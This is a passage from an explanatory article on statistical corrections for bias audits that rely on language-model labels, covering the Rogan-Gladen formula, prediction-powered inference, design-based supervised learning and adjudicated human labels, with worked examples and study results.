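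A researcher who was free to choose among the tested models and prompts could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and for 70% using only the seven best models. Prompt design appeared to matter very little, since a prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers' regression explained. However, the regression explained only 15% of the total variation and did not measure the effect of individual wordings.

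Baumann and colleagues treated the result from human labels as correct, although it also comes from a limited sample. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the 31% may not apply to bias labels, which are often contested. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger ones did better, so current models may be wrong less often.

Newer models still make errors that affect comparisons. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare the share of hate speech on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. The differences between platforms based on the model's uncorrected labels were typically 5.5 percentage points away from those based on human labels.

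### A correction for a single rate

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works for flagging models. It starts from the earlier formula for the share of texts that a model flags. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, that formula simplifies to

flagged share = *f* + *p*(1 − *m* − *f*).

Solving for the prevalence gives

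*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

In the invented corpus, the model flags 8.25% of texts, with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The corrected prevalence is (0.0825 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 5%, which matches the true prevalence.

The denominator, 0.65, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that flags biased and unbiased texts at the same rate. Dividing by it enlarges any error in the numerator, so the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

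The corrected prevalence is also very sensitive to the false alarm rate when biased texts are rare. If the auditor estimates that rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected prevalence is 6.4%, and if the estimate is 6%, it is 3.5%. Measuring a false alarm rate of 5% to within one point takes about 1,800 unbiased texts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the formula to language models that grade answers, therefore adds a confidence interval to the corrected figure.

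Many studies have far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the output of a classifier that had labelled 91 of 94 negative examples correctly. The classifier's false alarm rate of 3.2% is based on only three errors, so the true rate could be from under 1% to about 9%. When the classifier flags less than 3.2% of items, the correction formula gives a negative prevalence, which the researchers replace with zero. A reader could mistake that zero for evidence that there was nothing to find.

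The formula can't help if the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model judge raised no flags in a batch of AI agents' conversations. The judge's recall in this study was about 20%, so the lack of flags showed very little about how many problems the batch contained.

### Borrowed error rates

The formula requires the model's error rates on the corpus being audited. Suppose an auditor instead takes them from a published benchmark, where the biased texts are blunter than those in the invented corpus and the unbiased texts are easier to recognise. The model's miss rate on the benchmark is 15% and its false alarm rate is 3%, which give a corrected prevalence of 6.4% for the invented corpus. This figure is too high, but it looks reasonable and nothing in the calculation shows the error.

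If the benchmark's unbiased texts are instead harder to label, so that the false alarm rate is 10%, and the miss rate is still correct at 30%, the formula gives −2.9%. A negative percentage is impossible here, so the auditor can at least see that there is a problem.

Using one pair of error rates to correct the results for several groups causes a similar error. In the earlier example, groups A and B faced equal amounts of bias, but the model missed 10% of the biased texts about A and 50% of those about B. It also wrongly flagged 2% of the unbiased texts about A and 8% of those about B.

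| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Flagged by the model | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Corrected with the overall error rates | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Corrected with each group's error rates | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Correcting with the overall error rates makes the comparison worse. The formula subtracts the same amount from both flagged shares and then divides both by 0.65, so the false gap grows from 3.7 to 5.7 points.

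*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this error in real data. Mistral Large marked biology answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the marks put it 12.7 points behind. Mistral had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting the marks with the same error rates for both models made Gemma appear 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

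Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge was too inaccurate for the correction to be useful. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each thing being compared and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. A bias auditor would do this for each target group.

The lack of a significant difference in J between two models isn't enough to justify using the same error rates to correct both. On mathematics questions, the two models had almost equal accuracy, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

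### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a rate without estimating the miss rate and false alarm rate separately. People label a random sample of the corpus, including texts that the model did not flag. The auditor then compares the model's flags in the sample with its flags in the whole corpus:

estimate = biased share of sample + *w* × (flagged share of corpus − flagged share of sample).

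The weight *w* sets how much the model's labels count. When *w* is 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and when it is 1, the estimate is the share of the corpus that the model flagged minus the amount by which the model overcounted in the sample.

Suppose people label 1,000 random texts from the invented corpus and call 58 of them biased, while the model flags 95. The human labels alone give a prevalence of 5.8%. But the model flagged 9.5% of the sample and only 8.25% of the corpus, which suggests that biased texts are overrepresented in the sample. Subtracting the full 1.25-point difference, a weight of 1, lowers the estimate to 4.55%. A weight of 0.41 gives 5.3%, the closest of the three estimates to the true 5%.

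*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight. For a very large corpus and yes-or-no labels, it is the share of flagged texts that are biased minus the share of unflagged texts that are biased. In the invented corpus, these shares are 42% and 1.6%, so the best weight is about 0.41. Counting a flag as a whole biased text gives it too much influence, because a flagged text is only about 41 percentage points more likely to be biased than an unflagged one.

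The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to a very large corpus with the same prevalence and error rates. It shows the typical error with 1,000 human labels.

| Method | Variance per labelled text | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.048 | 0.69 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 0.061 | 0.78 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.41 | 0.035 | 0.59 points |
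| Rogan and Gladen's formula, error rates from the same sample | 0.132 | 1.15 points |

Giving the model's labels full weight makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them would. With the best weight, they save some human work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), which uses the method to compare machine-translation systems, shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic scores. In the invented corpus, the correlation is 0.51, so the saving is about 27%. The model, which labels 94% of texts correctly, would let the auditor collect about 735 human labels instead of 1,000.

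In practice, the auditor has to estimate the best weight from the labelled sample. With only about five biased texts in a sample of 100, the estimate could be far from 0.41.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They kept 10% of the human choices, between 41 and 49 for each comparison, and used GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. The 90% intervals for the share of choices that one chatbot won were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the best weight and 35 to 44 with full weight. Rogan and Gladen's formula gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, intervals based on uncorrected labels never contained the true share.

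### Design-based supervised learning

An auditor often wants more than one overall rate, such as a comparison of groups or a trend over time. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Naoki Egami and colleagues published in 2023, corrects every text's label before the analysis. People label a sample in which every text had a known chance of being included. A statistical model then predicts the human label for every text from the flagging model's label and other information, such as the platform or date. For a text that people labelled,

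corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / sampling probability.

For texts outside the sample, the corrected label is the prediction. Each sampled text represents others like it that nobody read, so the auditor multiplies the prediction's error by 20 if the text had a one-in-twenty chance of being sampled. The auditor then uses the corrected labels in place of human ones to calculate an average or fit a regression.

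The sample of unflagged texts described earlier is a simple case of this method. Reviewers read all 825 flagged texts and 500 of the 9,175 unflagged ones, so the sampling probability was 1 for flagged texts and 0.0545 for unflagged texts. If the prediction for every unflagged text is 0 ("not biased"), each of the 8 biased texts that reviewers found among the 500 has a corrected label of 1 / 0.0545, or about 18.35. Together, these labels add up to an estimated 147 misses, the same as before.

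Poor predictions make the results less precise but don't bias them, because the sampled human labels correct the errors on average. The flagging model's error rates can therefore differ between groups, but each group needs enough human labels to give a useful estimate.

The sampling probabilities must be known, and none can be zero. Suppose reviewers had read 500 unflagged texts that users complained about and found 40 biased ones. Multiplying by 18 would give 720 misses, which is probably too many because users are likely to have complained about the worst texts. If the reviewers had skipped all comments under ten words, no correction could show how many of those were biased. An auditor must therefore plan the sample in advance and record each text's probability of selection. Auditors usually cannot work out these probabilities afterwards if the review followed no written rule.

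Wang and Li tested both methods on 2,974 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They repeatedly drew 300 comments, revealed their human labels, and estimated how the shares of hate speech and other labels differed between platforms. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model labels | 4.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
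| Human labels only | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Giving the model's yes-or-no labels full weight was again worse than ignoring them. Design-based supervised learning did modestly better than human labels alone for all three models, and also on the other two datasets, one of news sentences and one of protest reports. For hate speech, the uncorrected labels from Qwen3-32B gave the most accurate result, but a researcher could not know this without human labels for comparison. More human labels would reduce the error of the corrected results but not of the uncorrected ones.

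Wang and Li also found an easy way to improve the corrections, by having each model return a probability for every category. The corrections always worked better with these probabilities than with the single most likely label. With design-based supervised learning, the error fell by 0.6% to 4.1%. On the news sentences, this was equivalent to needing 6% to 12% fewer human judgements. The method worked even with inaccurate probabilities, as long as a higher probability tended to mean that more people would choose the label.

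### More missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, *confidence-driven inference*, which has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. When they added some human labels to the model's labels without any correction, they found a significant difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Confidence-driven inference brought this down to about 5%, the intended rate, with only 100 human labels.

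But the corrected analyses also missed real differences more often than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. This is mostly because they reflect the real uncertainty. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of model labels as correct, so it finds many differences, both real and false. A corrected analysis depends mainly on the human labels. If 5% of one group's texts and 2.5% of another's are biased, a sample of 50 texts from each group will contain about two or three biased texts from the first and one from the second, which is too few for any method to establish a difference.

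Using only human labels worked surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, false differences appeared in about 10% of cases. With 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model.

This seems to conflict with Wang and Li's finding that corrected estimates were more accurate than human labels alone. But Wang and Li measured how far an estimate was from the right value, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether a test gave the right result. Baumann and colleagues also covered many more tasks, including some with rare labels, where a correction based on a small sample can be unreliable. A correction also helps little when the model's labels correlate weakly with the human ones, so an auditor who can collect 1,000 human labels may do nearly as well with a simple random sample.

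### Setting limits on the model's error rates

With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose restricting them to a plausible range set by the labelled sample. With the error rates limited in this way, their method searches for the combination of prevalence, recall and false alarm rate that best fits both the human and the model labels.

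The model flagged four of the five biased texts in the earlier sample. For that sample, the method would give a 75% interval for recall of about 52% to 89%. The interval narrows as the auditor collects more labels.

This makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias, because the true recall will sometimes lie outside the range. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, up to 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version with separate error rates for different levels of model confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to 30% relative to the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest. If the bias favours one group over another, even a small amount may matter more to an auditor comparing groups than a steadier estimate.

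### Corrections carry over the annotators' blind spots

All these methods move the result towards the reference labels, so if the annotators consistently miss some kind of bias, the corrected result will leave it out too. Wang and Li state that correction "cannot correct systematic errors shared by the reference labels themselves".

In the earlier example of texts that mainly the targeted group finds biased, majority votes labelled about 65 of the 500 biased texts as unbiased. If those votes were used as reference labels, every statistically unbiased correction would, on average, estimate a prevalence of 4.35% instead of 5%.

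The correction can even discard the model's correct detections, since the model had flagged about 45 of those 65 texts. If most of the 65 were about group B, the corrected figures would show less bias against B than against A, although the true amounts were equal. A narrow confidence interval would make this false difference look reliable, because the interval measures only sampling uncertainty.

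### Correcting the human labels too

Many projects have two ordinary annotators label each text and ask an expert to decide some of the disputed cases, which is called *adjudication*. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the design-based method to such projects. They use the adjudicated texts to correct the ordinary annotators' labels, and then use the corrected human labels to correct the model's. The first step has the same form as before:

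corrected human label = prediction + (adjudicated label − prediction) / adjudication probability.

The prediction now also uses the two annotators' labels. For a text that nobody adjudicated, the prediction stands.

The annotators do not have to be independent or unbiased. They can share a blind spot, as long as the adjudicators don't share it and each text has a known, nonzero chance of adjudication. Some texts on which the annotators agree must therefore be adjudicated too. Suppose two annotators both label 900 texts unbiased, but an adjudicator would call 20 of them biased because they contain a coded insult that neither annotator knows. A project that adjudicates only disagreements will miss all 20. If it also sends a random tenth of the agreed texts to the adjudicator, it should find about two, each of which counts as ten when the project estimates the total.

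Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data in which annotators tended to make errors on the same difficult texts. Taking the majority label as correct gave a regression coefficient at least 0.41 below its true value of 1, and the 95% intervals never contained that value. With the new method, the intervals contained it in 94% to 96% of runs. Using only the adjudicated labels was equally valid but less precise. Adding the ordinary labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% when they carried useful information, and by almost nothing when the annotators and the model were both inaccurate and few texts were adjudicated.

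They found a similar pattern in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. The labels treated as correct came from a separate panel of crowdworkers, so the test shows that the method can recover that panel's view. It does not show whether the panel recognised every attack.

The method assumes that the adjudicated label is correct. In one simulation, Chew and Williams made the adjudicators wrong on 5% of texts, with three times as many errors in one half of the data as in the other. The estimate was 0.13 too low, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. An adjudicator from the same narrow pool as the annotators would probably miss many of the same texts, while a panel that includes members of the targeted groups could catch some of them.
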